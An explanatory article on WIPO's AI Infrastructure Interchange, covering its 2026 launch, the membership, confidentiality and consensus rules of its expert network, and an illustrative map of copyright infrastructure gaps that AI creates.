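# WIPO's AI Infrastructure Interchange

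## What WIPO launched and why

The AI Infrastructure Interchange (AIII, pronounced "A-triple-I") is a forum where technical experts discuss how the technical infrastructure of the intellectual property (IP) system can handle artificial intelligence. That infrastructure includes the codes that identify songs and books, the information attached to digital files, hidden marks in images and sound, and the systems that handle permissions and payments. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents, copyright, trademarks and related rights, launched the forum at its Geneva headquarters on 17 March 2026. The forum cannot make law or policy.

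WIPO says more than 1,700 people registered for the launch, which people could also follow online, but fewer may have attended. On the same day, WIPO announced the first members of the Technical Exchange Network (TEN), more than 90 experts from dozens of countries who do AIII's detailed work in members-only meetings. They include creators, rightsholders (the people and companies that own or control the rights in a work), and experts from technology firms, AI developers, universities and civil society. The network reports to a public Annual Meeting, which WIPO moved from 2 October to 11 November 2026.

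In *Opening Remarks to Launch of WIPO's AI Infrastructure Interchange*, WIPO's Director General, Daren Tang (2026), promised "a neutral, open and professional space" where creators, rightsholders, developers and technical experts could exchange ideas and look for practical solutions. The subjects he listed included access to data at scale, standards for identification and attribution, rights management, and the use of AI to enforce IP rights. He also named watermarking, which embeds a signal in content that a detector can find later, and fingerprinting, which recognizes known content from its own features.

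### Who makes the rules at WIPO

WIPO's 194 Member States govern the organization. They meet in the Assemblies, approve the budget and negotiate treaties. The permanent staff, called the Secretariat, works under the Director General, prepares the meetings and runs the services. Companies and inventors file hundreds of thousands of applications a year through its international registries for patents, trademarks and designs. The Secretariat also helps to settle disputes and trains officials. The International Publishers Association noted that AIII came from the Secretariat, as a joint project of its IP and Frontier Technologies Division and its Copyright Management Division.

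WIPO's member states are responsible for norm-setting, the negotiation of treaties, recommendations and other rules for states to follow, which usually takes a long time. In 2024 they concluded two treaties, one on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge and the other on design law, both by consensus, which Tang called "all too rare". Copyright has moved more slowly. By July 2025 the members had been discussing a treaty for broadcasters for 25 years, and exceptions and limitations, the uses of a work that need no permission, for 13. The International Publishers Association reported that a number of states wanted no new items on the copyright committee's agenda until it had resolved one of the two. Any proposal for rules on AI and copyright would have had to wait behind them. WIPO does not give this as a reason for creating AIII, but a forum that does not negotiate rules could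 avoid such delays.

Tang told the launch audience that AIII was not there "to set international norms, dictate policy or impose domestic legal standards". Legal and policy debate stays with the Standing Committees, the formal bodies where states negotiate, and with a new yearly Global Forum on AI and IP.

### IP infrastructure and one streamed song

WIPO's 2026 factsheet, *AI and IP Infrastructure*, defines infrastructure as "the systems, tools, and processes that power the modern IP ecosystem". These include copyright registers, watermarks, fingerprinting and identifiers, which are standard codes that each point to one work, recording, edition or person. They also include collective management organizations (CMOs), which license many rightsholders' works together and distribute the money. In most talk about AI, "infrastructure" means data centres and chips, but WIPO's FAQs on the forum,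 *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange*, expressly exclude computing power.

Suppose a singer writes a song, records it at home and wants it on a streaming service. The composition (the melody and words) and the recording are legally separate, and each earns money through its own channel. She uploads the audio file to a distributor, a company that supplies streaming services on behalf of artists, and the recording gets an International Standard Recording Code. She also registers the composition with her local collective management organization (CMO), which notes each writer's share, and the composition gets an International Standard Musical Work Code.

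The distributor sends the file to the streaming service with a message giving the title, the performers, the recording's code, the countries where the service may play it, and the terms for doing so. These details are metadata, information attached to or recorded about a work. The message follows a format from Digital Data Exchange (DDEX), a non-profit standards body that copyright owners and distributors set up in 2006. DDEX now has over 100 members. Without a shared format, every label would have to agree on one with every service.

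When somebody plays the song, the service logs the play against the recording's code, and later it totals the plays and reports them, again in a standard format. The money for the recording goes to the distributor, which passes on the singer's share. The money for the composition goes to the CMO or to a music publisher, which has to match the recording to the right composition before paying anyone. If the listener lives abroad, a foreign society may collect the money first and forward it. CISAC (2025), the international confederation that represents 227 such societies, told WIPO that these identifiers and networks are vital to correct payment.

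A misspelt name or a missing code can prevent a royalty from being paid, even when everyone agrees that the play took place. Much of the work is therefore clerical. Malumbo Mkandawire, who spoke at the launch, helps the Copyright Society of Malawi collect, verify and reconcile the usage data behind royalty payments, according to his profile in WIPO's *Program* (2026).

Other industries have built their own versions. Film and television have the Entertainment Identifier Registry, and books carry an International Standard Book Number (ISBN). José Borghino, secretary general of the International Publishers Association, told the launch meeting that the ISBN had been crucial in identifying the titles in Books3, a collection of pirated books that some AI companies had downloaded.

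WIPO's definition of "infrastructure" leaves out the sense used by advocates of "public AI", who apply the word to AI systems that are open to everyone and under democratic control. The Centre on Knowledge Governance, a group that studies IP policy, drew this contrast in *WIPO Launches Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange*. It concluded that tools for paying creators and letting them opt out serve some of the aims it cares about but not others.

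### What generative AI changes

A generative AI system produces text, images, sound or video on request. To build one, a developer trains a model on an enormous number of examples, using a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model can produce similar material. Many of the examples have owners, and WIPO says such a tool may have been trained on billions of copyright-protected works.

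A streaming service records each play of the singer's song, and her royalties are based on those records. A developer who copies the song for training need not create any such record. The copy may come from a web page that the distributor has never heard of, and it often lacks the recording's code. Once trained, the model can generate any number of tracks, but none of them counts as a play of her song, so the royalty system has no event to log.

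Permission is also harder to manage for AI training than for streaming. A label can agree terms with a few dozen streaming services, but a developer who wanted to respect the wishes of everyone whose work might end up in a training set would have to gather, store and check billions of statements. Some would contradict each other, because two copies of the same photograph can carry different instructions. Others would have disappeared when somebody copied the file.

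AI outputs raise separate problems. Software can now produce songs, pictures and articles that until recently needed a human author, and WIPO notes that these may compete with human work on speed, volume, cost and personalization. It is still disputed whether some or all of them infringe the works used to train the model. A streaming service or CMO that wants to pay only for human work needs to know which tracks are AI-generated. Listeners and copyright offices may want the same information for different reasons. Developers want it too, because training on a lot of AI-generated material can make the next model worse. Since these users have different needs, the same label may not suit them all.

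Rights systems also differ by industry. The music and film businesses each built codes and messages for their own works and had little reason to make them compatible. A general-purpose model takes in text, images, sound and video, so a developer who wanted to clear rights in all of them would have to deal with several separate systems, some of which serve only particular countries.

Governments are weighing new laws on AI and copyright, and WIPO's case for a technical forum starts from the point that whatever they choose will need tools that work. A right to opt out of training is of little use if the programs that collect web pages cannot read the opt-out. This seems right, but how much tooling a country needs depends on its law. A country that lets developers train on anything they can lawfully read needs much less than one that requires licences, and AIII is supposed to stay neutral on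 that choice.

### From webinars to a forum

WIPO began a series of one-hour public webinars on copyright infrastructure on 17 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and planned further sessions about every two weeks. *New Webinar Series on Copyright Infrastructure* (2021) announced an opening session giving a European view, followed by sessions on sound recordings, DDEX, performers and musical works. The series had reached 30 sessions by 2023, with an audience of specialists. About 200 people attended the session of 16 February 2022 on ISNI, a standard number for the public names of creators. ISSN's *ISNI* (2022), a notice from the body responsible for the equivalent code for periodicals, described that as a good turnout.

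Meanwhile, the Secretariat was running a much larger series, the WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property and Frontier Technologies. By WIPO's count, this open discussion forum had drawn almost 14,000 people from 172 countries over five years. Its early sessions covered general AI policy, then data, IP administration, AI inventions and the metaverse. The eighth covered the output of generative AI, and the ninth and tenth covered the data that developers train it on.

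The eleventh session, held in Geneva on 23 and 24 April 2025, combined the two subjects. WIPO's *Provisional Program* (2025) lists an opening introduction to copyright infrastructure by Anna Vuopala of Finland's Ministry of Education and Culture. Google was to speak next about the copyright tools it had built for YouTube, as an example of infrastructure solving a problem created by new technology. Panels on training data and on AI outputs were to follow.

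One item on that programme looks like a forerunner of AIII. WIPO paired Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained, a group that certifies AI companies for training with consent, with Andrew Gass, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, one to speak from the rightsholders' side and the other from the developers'. Their subject was text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of material, which some countries allow unless the rightsholder opts out. WIPO took the legal arguments as well known and asked the two speakers whether such exceptions and opt-outs work in practice with today's infrastructure. Another speaker, the consultant Bill Rosenblatt, was to explain how to make separate systems exchange data whatever the law ends up requiring. WIPO later credited this session with shaping AIII because it had brought out the need to move beyond policy discussion to operational and technical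 detail.

Less than three months later, Tang announced AIII to the Member States in his report to the July 2025 Assemblies. He described a forum on "digital identifiers and other metadata" that would start in December (WIPO, 2025). The International Publishers Association, which met Tang during the Assemblies, understood that AIII would look at how identifiers and metadata could help distinguish AI-made music from human-made music, on a voluntary basis and without norm-setting. By the time the forum opened, three months later than planned, its agenda had grown to include watermarking, fingerprinting, access to data and enforcement.

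In the interval, the Secretariat produced *The Road to AIII*, a five-episode video podcast. It explained what IP infrastructure is, how various industries had built theirs, how earlier technologies had affected it and how generative AI might. WIPO thanked 23 guests by name. At least five of them, including Vuopala, had been on the programme of the eleventh Conversation, so a group was already forming around the project. In the last episode, Dante Cid, president of the Brazilian Publishers Association, argued that publishers can supply AI companies with reliable, high-quality content.

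The rules for the expert network took effect on 26 January 2026. WIPO's *Framework for the Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange (AIII) Technical Exchange Network (TEN)* (2026) sets five objectives for the network's members: to identify possible technical solutions that address the problems and opportunities generative AI creates, share current methods (partly through a repository of papers), learn from one another, develop a common vocabulary, and encourage cooperation across industries and countries. The network discusses solutions but has no mandate to design or build them. *Morocco* (2026), a note on the launch by the law firm Saba IP, wrongly says that the network would "develop and test" such tools.

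### The launch on 17 March

The programme ran from ten in the morning until five, and the ministers spoke straight after Tang. Ernest Urtasun, culture minister of Spain, the guest country, argued that every use of protected works, including by AI, should rest on authorisation, remuneration, recognition and transparency. He thought transparency was probably the hardest of the four, and the one the others depend on. A composer who cannot find out that a developer used her music has nothing to license and no basis for a claim. Urtasun wanted developers to disclose the copyrighted material they train on, and said European Union rules already require it.

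In La Moncloa's *Urtasun defends copyright in the face of the advance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Spanish government presented AIII as, among other things, a space to debate what the cultural sector wants from the regulation of AI and copyright. Tang had just ruled out a very similar role for AIII when speaking to the room.

Morocco sent Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, its minister for digital transition, who researched multi-agent AI systems before entering government. A speaker from the International Authors Forum praised her for saying that solutions should be open, responsive and inclusive, and credited Urtasun with calling for fair licensing infrastructure (Barone, *IAF Intervention at WIPO's AIII Launch*).

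The three keynote speakers were Chris Horton of Universal Music Group, the British recording artist Imogen Heap, and Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded the Tokyo AI developer Sakana AI in 2023. Horton has worked on Universal's digital distribution deals for more than 25 years, and more recently on AI deals and standards for labelling AI content. He also co-founded DDEX, and so helped build the systems used to pay for streamed songs. Heap spoke about why metadata matters to musicians and about Auracles, her project for bringing an artist's data together under a digital identity. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reported that when someone asked Heap whether she was optimistic about the creative industries, she said she had to be hopeful because so many people's livelihoods depended on it.

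A panel between the keynotes discussed what past technical collaborations can teach. It included Mark Isherwood of DDEX, Ana da Motta of Amazon Web Services, and Bruce MacCormack, who had worked with the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada to establish the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA maintains a standard for provenance records, which are signed histories of where a file came from and how it changed. MacCormack drew on that experience to describe how to get an industry to agree on policies and technical solutions for a shared problem. WIPO acknowledged in its programme notes that collaboration gets harder when there are legal and policy disputes as well as technical ones.

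DDEX and C2PA show that competitors, and even companies on opposite sides of a contract, can agree on a format. They are imperfect precedents, though, because the labels and services behind DDEX had already accepted that music on a streaming service needs a licence, and they needed an efficient way to handle the licences. Many AI developers and rightsholders still disagree about whether training needs a licence. A message format cannot settle that disagreement, and some of the people who would have to adopt the format may prefer to wait for the courts.

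Other speakers had different priorities. The Centre on Knowledge Governance quoted Kenichiro Natsume, an Assistant Director General of WIPO, as saying that "the answer lies in various tools", among them watermarks, metadata and digital IDs. The centre also had the impression that music, and models that imitate voices or actors, were a core concern of the project. Cid, the Brazilian publisher, warned against a single solution for every creative sector. The International Publishers Association reported that Guoyi Zhao of RELX, a publishing and information group, said the best AI tools would need high-quality content, most of it under copyright, and that without it AI would be like a tree without roots. The last panel included Vered Horesh of Bria, an Israeli company that, unusually for an AI company, builds image models from licensed material and has patented a way of paying content owners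 according to their influence on an output. The list of speakers included nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, the developers whose training practices had caused most of the argument.

The Secretariat said the network would begin with a mapping exercise, surveying existing copyright infrastructure and listing the technical problems and opportunities that AI creates for the creative industries. Comparing the two would produce topics for closer work. States and observers then had 45 minutes for statements from the floor, and authors' and publishers' groups used some of that time to make requests. WIPO insists that AIII concerns every kind of IP right, and it expects inventors, for instance, to need ways of tracking what a person and an AI tool each contributed. But the mapping exercise and most of WIPO's examples are about copyright. The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *From AI Policy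 to AI Infrastructure* dates the start of AIII's operations to April 2026, the month after the launch.

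## How the expert network admits members and takes decisions

AIII's detailed work takes place in the closed meetings of the Technical Exchange Network, so the network's membership matters. WIPO chooses the members under the network's framework, a document marked version 1 that also sets the rules for meetings, publications and money.

Applicants fill in a form on WIPO's website, either as individuals, who serve in a personal capacity, or on behalf of a legal entity such as a company or an association. All applicants promise in writing to uphold the network's objectives and values and to take an active part. The Secretariat reviews the evidence, writes to applicants if it has questions, and decides whether to admit them. The framework has no appeal procedure and does not oblige the Secretariat to explain a refusal.

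Membership is open to people from the private sector, academia and civil society. There is no category for government officials, which is a little odd, because some states run copyright registers and WIPO counts those as IP infrastructure. An earlier factsheet, WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange (AIII)*, offered states a separate Government Expert Group if they wanted one.

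### Individuals

An individual has to meet just one of four criteria. Past work counts, so a retired engineer can apply.

- Technical work on infrastructure for AI and IP, or on other IP infrastructure with lessons for AI.
- A technical job at an AI developer or at an organization that works on such infrastructure.
- A senior position at a start-up or a small or medium-sized company in the field, together with a technical background. The job title can be founder or chief executive.
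- Experience as a rightsholder or creator, such as a musician or photographer, who can engage with the technical side without being an expert in it.

WIPO's Secretariat looks for people who have built, installed or maintained something. Managing a project does not count as technical work by itself. The work can be in any of thirteen areas given as examples, or in something similar. These areas include blocking unwanted bots, running marketplaces that deliver content for AI training, and unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training examples from a model.

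Applicants are rejected by default if their roles focus on sales, marketing, policy, lobbying, public relations, law, regulation or compliance. They can still be admitted if they offer "a compelling basis" for thinking they can contribute substantively to technical discussions. WIPO wants to keep the network purely technical, and without such a rule the argument over whether AI training needs a licence could dominate meetings.

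The Secretariat's rule of turning lawyers away by default probably helps, but it also loses the network useful legal expertise, since many of the technical questions are partly legal. For example, members discussing a machine-readable opt-out need to know whether a given country's law treats indexing a page for search and copying it for training as separate uses. If it does, a single yes-or-no signal is too crude. A copyright lawyer would know, but an engineer may well not.

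### Organizations

To join, an organization has to show both a legitimate interest and expertise. It has a legitimate interest if it owns or administers a catalogue of rights, or if it develops AI tools, tools for problems where AI and IP meet, or relevant standards. It can prove its expertise through its own technical work or by belonging to a standards body. The skills of contractors it hires do not count.

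It may name up to two representatives. At least one must meet one of the criteria for individuals and must not work mainly on public policy, regulation, government engagement or diplomacy.

This will be easy for a large company but hard for an authors' association with a staff of one lawyer and one administrator. The association could name an author who has helped to test AI tools, because the creators' criterion also applies to representatives, and it could join a standards body to prove its expertise. But joining takes time and often requires a fee, and small creators' groups tend to be short of time and money.

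The Secretariat tries to maximize diversity among applicants in geography, gender, industry, type of organization and company size, though WIPO has set no quotas. This aim can conflict with WIPO's promise that participation will be "open to all eligible technical experts". For example, a tenth American music-technology firm that met every criterion could fairly complain if the Secretariat rejected it to keep a balance. But if the Secretariat has to admit such firms, the diversity aims affect little beyond whom WIPO encourages to apply. English is the network's only working language, according to WIPO's *AIII Technical Exchange Network*. This also works against geographical diversity.

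WIPO chose the first members quickly, announcing them 50 days after the framework took effect. It had to keep its call for applications open for at least 30 of those days, so if the call opened the day the framework took effect, the Secretariat had at most 20 days to assess everyone. People can now apply at any time, and the Secretariat has to decide on new members at least every six months. Deciding in batches makes it easier to compare candidates and monitor the balance of the membership, but an expert who applies just after one round may miss half a year of meetings.

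### Three invented applicants

A film composer who has spent six months testing an AI tool with its developer could apply as an individual under the criterion for creators. The tool drafts orchestral sketches, and she has told the developer where it loses her edits and which of its files drop her name. She does not need to be able to program. She closely matches WIPO's own example of a suitable creator, somebody who has worked with a developer to test whether a tool is practical. She would still have to describe the technical side of her work, and having used the tool and disliked it would not be enough. If the developer pays her a share of its sales, she has a direct financial interest and must not promote the tool in meetings.

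Suppose a record label's lobbyist also applies in his own name. His job is to persuade legislators that AI training needs a licence, so the Secretariat should reject him. If he spent ten years building the label's royalty database before moving into lobbying, he meets the criterion on technical contributions, but his present role still triggers the default rejection and he has to rely on the exception. His database work sounds like a compelling basis, but WIPO gives no examples of one, and a reviewer could reasonably accept or reject him.

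The lobbyist can join more easily through his employer. The label owns a catalogue of rights, and if it belongs to DDEX, the body behind the music industry's message formats, it can also show expertise. It can then name one of its engineers as the technical representative and the lobbyist as the other representative. The rule that kept him out as an individual therefore has little practical effect beyond requiring him to join with a colleague.

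A company that makes watermarking software names an engineer and its head of public policy. The head of public policy may attend the network's meetings only when the engineer does, so if the engineer is ill, nobody from the company can take part. If the engineer resigns, the company must tell the Secretariat in writing and nominate a replacement. The Secretariat can end the company's membership if the replacement does not qualify.

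The condition applies only to meetings. Members also work together on an online platform with its own terms of use, and nothing in the framework stops the head of public policy from posting there without the engineer. The engineer also does not have to speak in meetings, so a company could send one just to let its head of public policy attend.

Still, a decent argument for allowing the pairing is that companies are often reluctant to let an engineer speak alone on a subject their lawyers are fighting over. A complete ban might have kept some of them away. WIPO named 16 speakers at the launch, many of them from companies that were due to join. According to WIPO's profiles, the Cloudflare speaker was a lawyer, and those from Amazon Web Services and RELX worked on public policy or government affairs. Without the exception for individuals, each of the three could enter the network only alongside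 a technical colleague.

Chris Horton, Universal's keynote speaker, has two computer science degrees and a technical job, but also works on policy initiatives. The Secretariat has to judge whether a role like this is "primarily focused" on policy.

### Who has joined

WIPO's figure of more than 90 counts experts, and the number of members may be lower because an organization can send two people. Under the framework, WIPO is to publish a list of members on the AIII website and update it whenever somebody joins or leaves. In November 2026, the forum's main page listed only types of members, such as technology companies, creators and academia, and no names.

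Voice-Swap, a company that makes AI versions of singers' voices, announced in *Voice-Swap joins WIPO's TEN alongside Google, Anthropic, UMG & more* (McGlynn, 2026) that it was in the first group of members. The post listed Google, Anthropic, Cloudflare, Universal Music Group, Warner Music Group and SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and other performers, among its fellow members. It also named BMAT, which tracks where music is played, and Beatdapp, which detects fraudulent streams. McGlynn wrote that Voice-Swap had been "elected", but the Secretariat picks the members without an election.

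Google and Anthropic's membership matters because neither had a speaker at the launch, and a discussion of AI training without the large developers would have been rather one-sided. The named members lean towards music and North America, but this is weak evidence about the others, because a music company would naturally mention the ones its customers know. Without a full list, outsiders cannot check how well WIPO has met its diversity aims, or how many members are AI developers and how many are rightsholders.

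### Candour and confidentiality

The network must meet at least four times in a calendar year, mostly online. Members present case studies, discuss methods and agree on joint action. Meeting online is cheap and saves members a flight to Geneva, but those who don't know each other may take longer to build trust over video. WIPO has also committed to making some allowance for time zones, which must be difficult with members in dozens of countries.

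Meetings take place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for, or who else was there. For example, an engineer could tell her colleagues that a common image watermark fails after two rounds of compression, but not that the watermark's maker had admitted it.

WIPO has added a stricter rule that members must keep secret anything marked confidential, whoever said it. The framework does not specify who may apply the marking or whether anyone can challenge it. A member could mark an entire presentation confidential, and the others could then no longer reuse what they had heard.

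WIPO says it closes the meetings because they need "a trusted, constructive environment". This is plausible, since record companies have sued AI developers over training data, and an engineer's public admission of a fault might later appear in a court filing. The Rule protects participants only partly, because it is a promise among them and would not stop a court from ordering disclosure. Still, people probably speak more freely under it than they would in front of journalists.

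Under the Chatham House Rule, nobody may tell people outside the network who said what. Suppose word gets out that "the experts" doubt whether labels on AI-generated audio can survive conversion to another file format. That doubt deserves more weight if it came from an independent researcher who ran the test than if it came from a company that would rather not label its audio. Transparency is one of the network's values, but WIPO defines it as openness within the network, with due regard for business sensitivities. The Centre on Knowledge Governance has asked what role researchers and civil society will play in shaping WIPO's AI work. Closed meetings make it harder for these groups to judge what they are being asked to trust.

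Members also promise to avoid policy advocacy and not to promote any standard, tool, system or product in which they have a direct financial interest. Without the second promise, members could use meetings to sell their products. It can be hard to apply, because the meetings exist partly to hear case studies, and the person who knows most about a tool is usually the person who sells it. An engineer who reports how often her company's watermark survives cropping is giving members useful evidence, but if she leaves out the tests it failed, she is promoting the product, and listeners may not be able to tell.

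Policy is no easier to keep out of the discussions. A member can presumably explain that two copies of a photograph carry contradictory instructions and that a crawler has no way to choose between them. If the member adds that crawlers should therefore leave both copies alone, some members may take this as a sensible engineering default and others as a demand for opt-in licensing. The Secretariat would have to decide. It can end the membership of anyone who breaks the framework or whose conduct is inconsistent with WIPO's objectives and values, but the framework contains no milder penalty, such as a warning.

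### Consensus and publication

The network takes all its decisions and recommendations by consensus, with no fallback vote. WIPO does not define consensus in the framework, but in international meetings it normally means that nobody present objects strongly enough to block a proposal.

The network decides by consensus. The Secretariat picks the members, so if they voted, the number of developers and rightsholders it admitted could determine the outcome. Consensus avoids this, and governments have more reason to listen to a recommendation that a record company and an AI developer both accept than to one that passed by 50 votes to 40. But a single determined member may be able to block a recommendation. With as few as four meetings a year, each objection could cause a three-month delay unless the members resolve it on the platform. They may also agree on a recommendation so general that nobody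 has to change anything.

Reports should be easier to produce than recommendations, because WIPO requires the network's outputs to reflect the range of members' views. A report can therefore record that developers and labels disagree about, for example, the cost of logging every file used in training. The line between a report and a recommendation is less clear. WIPO lists guidelines among the possible outputs, and a guideline advising developers to log the source of each file is effectively a recommendation. A member who disliked it would have good reason to call it one and insist on consensus.

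The other outputs WIPO has in mind are case studies, reports and a collection of technical papers. The network has no mandate to build technology. This makes it easier for competitors to talk, because joining a discussion does not commit them to a product, and it keeps WIPO from competing with bodies like DDEX. It also means that a good idea may never be built, although people outside the network are free to take it up. The limit on building is not entirely clear, because WIPO advertises "collaborative projects" as a benefit of membership and the Secretariat's duties include coordinating the implementation of agreed initiatives.

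The framework seems to contradict itself on publication. In the section on outputs, WIPO undertakes to publish all of them, but under the section on communication, only "select outputs" may become public through the Secretariat's channels, and only with members' consent. The latter section is about making outputs public, and selecting some means holding others back, though it may be meant to cover only publicity, such as newsletters and announcements. The FAQs support full publication, since WIPO promises there that the network's outputs "will be publicly shared".

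The difference would matter if someone objected to an output. Suppose twelve members write a report on how often detection tools mistake human work for AI-generated work, and a company that sells one of the tools objects to its release. The report would still come out if all outputs are public, but if publication needs consent, the company may be able to block it, depending on whose consent counts. WIPO has not specified whether consent would have to come from the report's contributors, every member, or the network as a whole acting by consensus.

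### Ownership, money and changes to the rules

Members who contribute to an output own it and hold the right to use it, on terms they agree case by case. This should reassure companies that worry about handing their know-how to a UN agency, but it makes the outputs less useful to everyone else. If twenty members write a guide and a copyright office in Malawi wants to translate it, the office may need permission from all twenty. WIPO published its own launch programme under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse the text with credit. It has set no such default for the network's papers, even though the forum is about making permissions easy to find.

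The framework also doesn't mention patents. Standards bodies commonly require members to disclose or license patents that cover a standard, so that nobody can help write the standard and then charge everyone for using it. The network probably doesn't need such a rule while it only discusses technology, but the gap would become more serious if its guidelines started to work like standards.

WIPO funds its work as the network's secretariat from its regular budget, so no company can gain influence by sponsoring that work. Members are unpaid under the framework and contribute according to their own interests and resources. An engineer at a large company can attend during paid working hours, while a composer may have to give up a day's fee. Over several years, this could skew participation towards well-funded organizations, even if the Secretariat balances admissions carefully. WIPO carries out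 the network's decisions only if it has the money, and those decisions do not change the budget that Member States approve.

WIPO publicly describes the Secretariat as a "convenor and facilitator" and says the experts set the direction of their work, but the framework gives the Secretariat the stronger role of leading and managing the network. The Secretariat can also amend the framework after consulting the members. Any member can propose a change, but amendments require neither the members' agreement nor that of Member States. WIPO could therefore fix a mistake such as the confusion over publication without giving anyone a veto. It could also relax the confidentiality rules against the wishes of companies that joined because of them. Those companies could do little except resign, which any member may do at any time by written notice.

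## Mapping the existing tools and finding the gaps

The network's first task is to draw up the map that the Secretariat announced at the launch, a structured list in two parts. The first part covers the tools, systems and processes that the creative industries already have or are developing. For the second, WIPO wants members to list the challenges and opportunities that AI creates for those industries, and to identify the ones that engineers can discuss without deciding policy. The results should largely determine what the network does next.

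Because each industry built its own tools, people in one often know little about another's. An audiobook publisher, for example, may not realize that song-recognition software might also recognize a narrator reading a chapter. If both industries appear on the same map, the publisher can try adapting that software before paying for something new. The map covers only the creative industries, though, and useful ideas may come from elsewhere. WIPO seems to have had this in mind when it scheduled ten minutes at the launch for Utkarsh Saxena, chief executive of the Indian company Adalat.ai, to talk about AI and infrastructure outside IP.

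The opportunities in the second part are mostly uses of AI itself. Two of WIPO's four example topics for the network are AI tools that help enforce IP rights and AI tools that help create new works. A CMO might also use AI to match misspelt names in its royalty data to the right composers.

Members need to agree on vocabulary before they can compare entries. A picture editor uses "attribution" to mean crediting the photographer, while a machine-learning researcher may use it to mean estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a model's output. If the editor writes on the map that attribution works well and the researcher writes that it hardly works, both may be right. One of the network's objectives is a common lexicon, which should prevent some of this confusion.

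### A small invented grid

Suppose the map has four rows, for music, publishing, film and visual art, and six columns, for jobs that IP infrastructure does:

- Identify: which work is this, and who owns it?
- Permit: what may other people do with it?
- Control access: who can get hold of the file?
- Mark: what signal or label shows where the file came from?
- Trace: where did the work end up?
- Pay: who owes money to whom?

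That gives 24 cells. To fill in the music row, suppose a developer copies the singer's home recording from a web page to train a music generator. The table shows this row vertically, with one simplified problem in each cell.

| Job | What the music industry has | What goes wrong | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Codes for the recording and the composition | The developer's copy has lost its codes | Unused tool |
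| Permit | Standard messages that state the terms for streaming | Two copies of the song carry contradictory instructions about training | Gap |
| Control access | Logins, and software that blocks unwanted bots | A fan's website hosts a copy with neither | Unused tool |
| Mark | Watermarks and provenance records | A generated track loses its label when somebody converts the file | Gap |
| Trace | Fingerprinting, which finds copies of the recording | A generated track resembles the song but reuses none of its audio | Gap |
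| Pay | Royalties for reported plays | The singer and the developer disagree about whether training requires payment | Dispute |

A simple way to sort the cells is to ask which problems would remain if everyone used the existing tools properly. Lost codes would no longer be a problem, because the recording already has a code and websites could keep it attached to the file. The developer could also fingerprint the copy and look the code up. Inventing another code would achieve little, because people who strip out the present one would strip out the new one too. Websites and developers lack a reason to keep the existing code or look it up.

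The existing tools leave a real gap in tracing the singer's influence on generated tracks. Fingerprinting can recognize her recording in a database, but a generated track may share no audio with that recording, so more fingerprinting would not help. Even a developer who wanted to pay her according to her influence on each track would still need a dependable way to measure it.

No tool can settle the payment dispute. Even if both sides accepted a perfect log showing that the developer copied the song three times on 4 May, they could still disagree about whether the developer owed anything for the copies. A court or a legislature could decide that, or the parties could agree on a licence. Better records would then help in calculating the amount.

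Many problems will not fit neatly into one of these categories. A record label, for example, may see the logging of training files as an unused tool, since streaming services have reported billions of plays for years. An engineer at an AI company may call it a gap, because a training set can contain billions of files from sources that nobody catalogued. The company's lawyers may worry that a rightsholder could demand the log in a lawsuit. If so, the dispute over licences is one reason the tool is missing or unused.

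Members also have some incentive to choose the category that suits them. A developer who would rather not pay can say the technology for paying does not exist yet. A software vendor may describe a failure of adoption as a gap, particularly if its own product would fill it. The map would therefore be much more useful if each entry explained its category, so that readers could disagree with the reasoning.

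The choice of columns matters too. Most of the thirteen kinds of AI infrastructure that WIPO lists as examples fit the grid fairly well, but unlearning does not, and neither do the guardrails that stop a model from producing unwanted material. The list includes content marketplaces but not payment itself. A network that took its columns straight from that list might overlook payment, the job that many creators care about most.

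The map also needs more than 24 cells. The answer for music in Sweden may be wrong for music in Malawi, and permission to train on a song is different from permission to look up its lyrics when a user asks a question. Dividing each cell by six world regions and these two uses would produce 288 cells. With more than 90 experts, that is only about three cells each, but some experts would have to describe regions or industries they barely know.

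### The first Annual Meeting

Moving the Annual Meeting from 2 October to 11 November gave the network 40 more days. It also put the meeting straight after WIPO's yearly policy forum on AI and IP (9 and 10 November, according to the Centre on Knowledge Governance). WIPO did not explain the change, but the new date let delegates attend both events in one trip, and WIPO invited participants from each event to a joint reception on the evening of 10 November.

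The meeting took place in Geneva and online. According to WIPO's *AIII Annual Meeting*, anybody could attend, while Member States and observers could also make statements ("interventions"). WIPO offered interpretation in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. This probably made the event easier for many delegates to follow than the network's own meetings, which are only in English.

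*WIPO's AIII Meeting* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a detailed account of the day published the same evening, calls for some caution because its analysis is credited to ChatGPT-6, and a chatbot can write a fluent summary of things that nobody said. At least one detail matches other evidence. In the post, Kenichiro Natsume of WIPO opens the meeting by dividing the organization's AI work into policy, technical infrastructure, implementation and capacity building. The Centre on Knowledge Governance had reported that Tang presented much the same four parts to the Assemblies in July, as the four wheels of a car. This is only a weak check, since a chatbot might have picked up the four parts from older material.

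Hetzscholdt reports that the Secretariat announced growth in the network's membership, counted as of 6 October, and in its activity. The network started work in April, so its members had about nine months to hold the year's four required meetings.

The post also mentions four focus groups, including ones on industry workflows, metadata framing and a taxonomy of AI-generated content. WIPO had planned to consider such groups later, "as the need arises". If the post is right, the need arose within about seven months. That would not be surprising, because details such as the definition of a metadata field are hard to settle in a meeting of 90 people. WIPO's framework has no rules on who may join a focus group, how it reports to the rest of the network, or whether it can publish anything on its own. Before the Annual Meeting, WIPO's page about the network did not mention the groups or what each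 should produce.

The taxonomy is the easiest of the three names to understand. According to Hetzscholdt, the meeting found the division between human-made and AI-generated content too simple for many purposes, including copyright, payment, awards and public funding. A singer who uses AI to remove a hum from her recording is in a very different position from someone who types a one-sentence prompt and uploads the result. Between them are people who write the words and have a model compose the tune, or the reverse. A taxonomy could give each case a name that distributors, prize juries and copyright offices all understand. They could still apply different rules to each case, but with less confusion because they would define the terms the same way.

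### Problems in each industry

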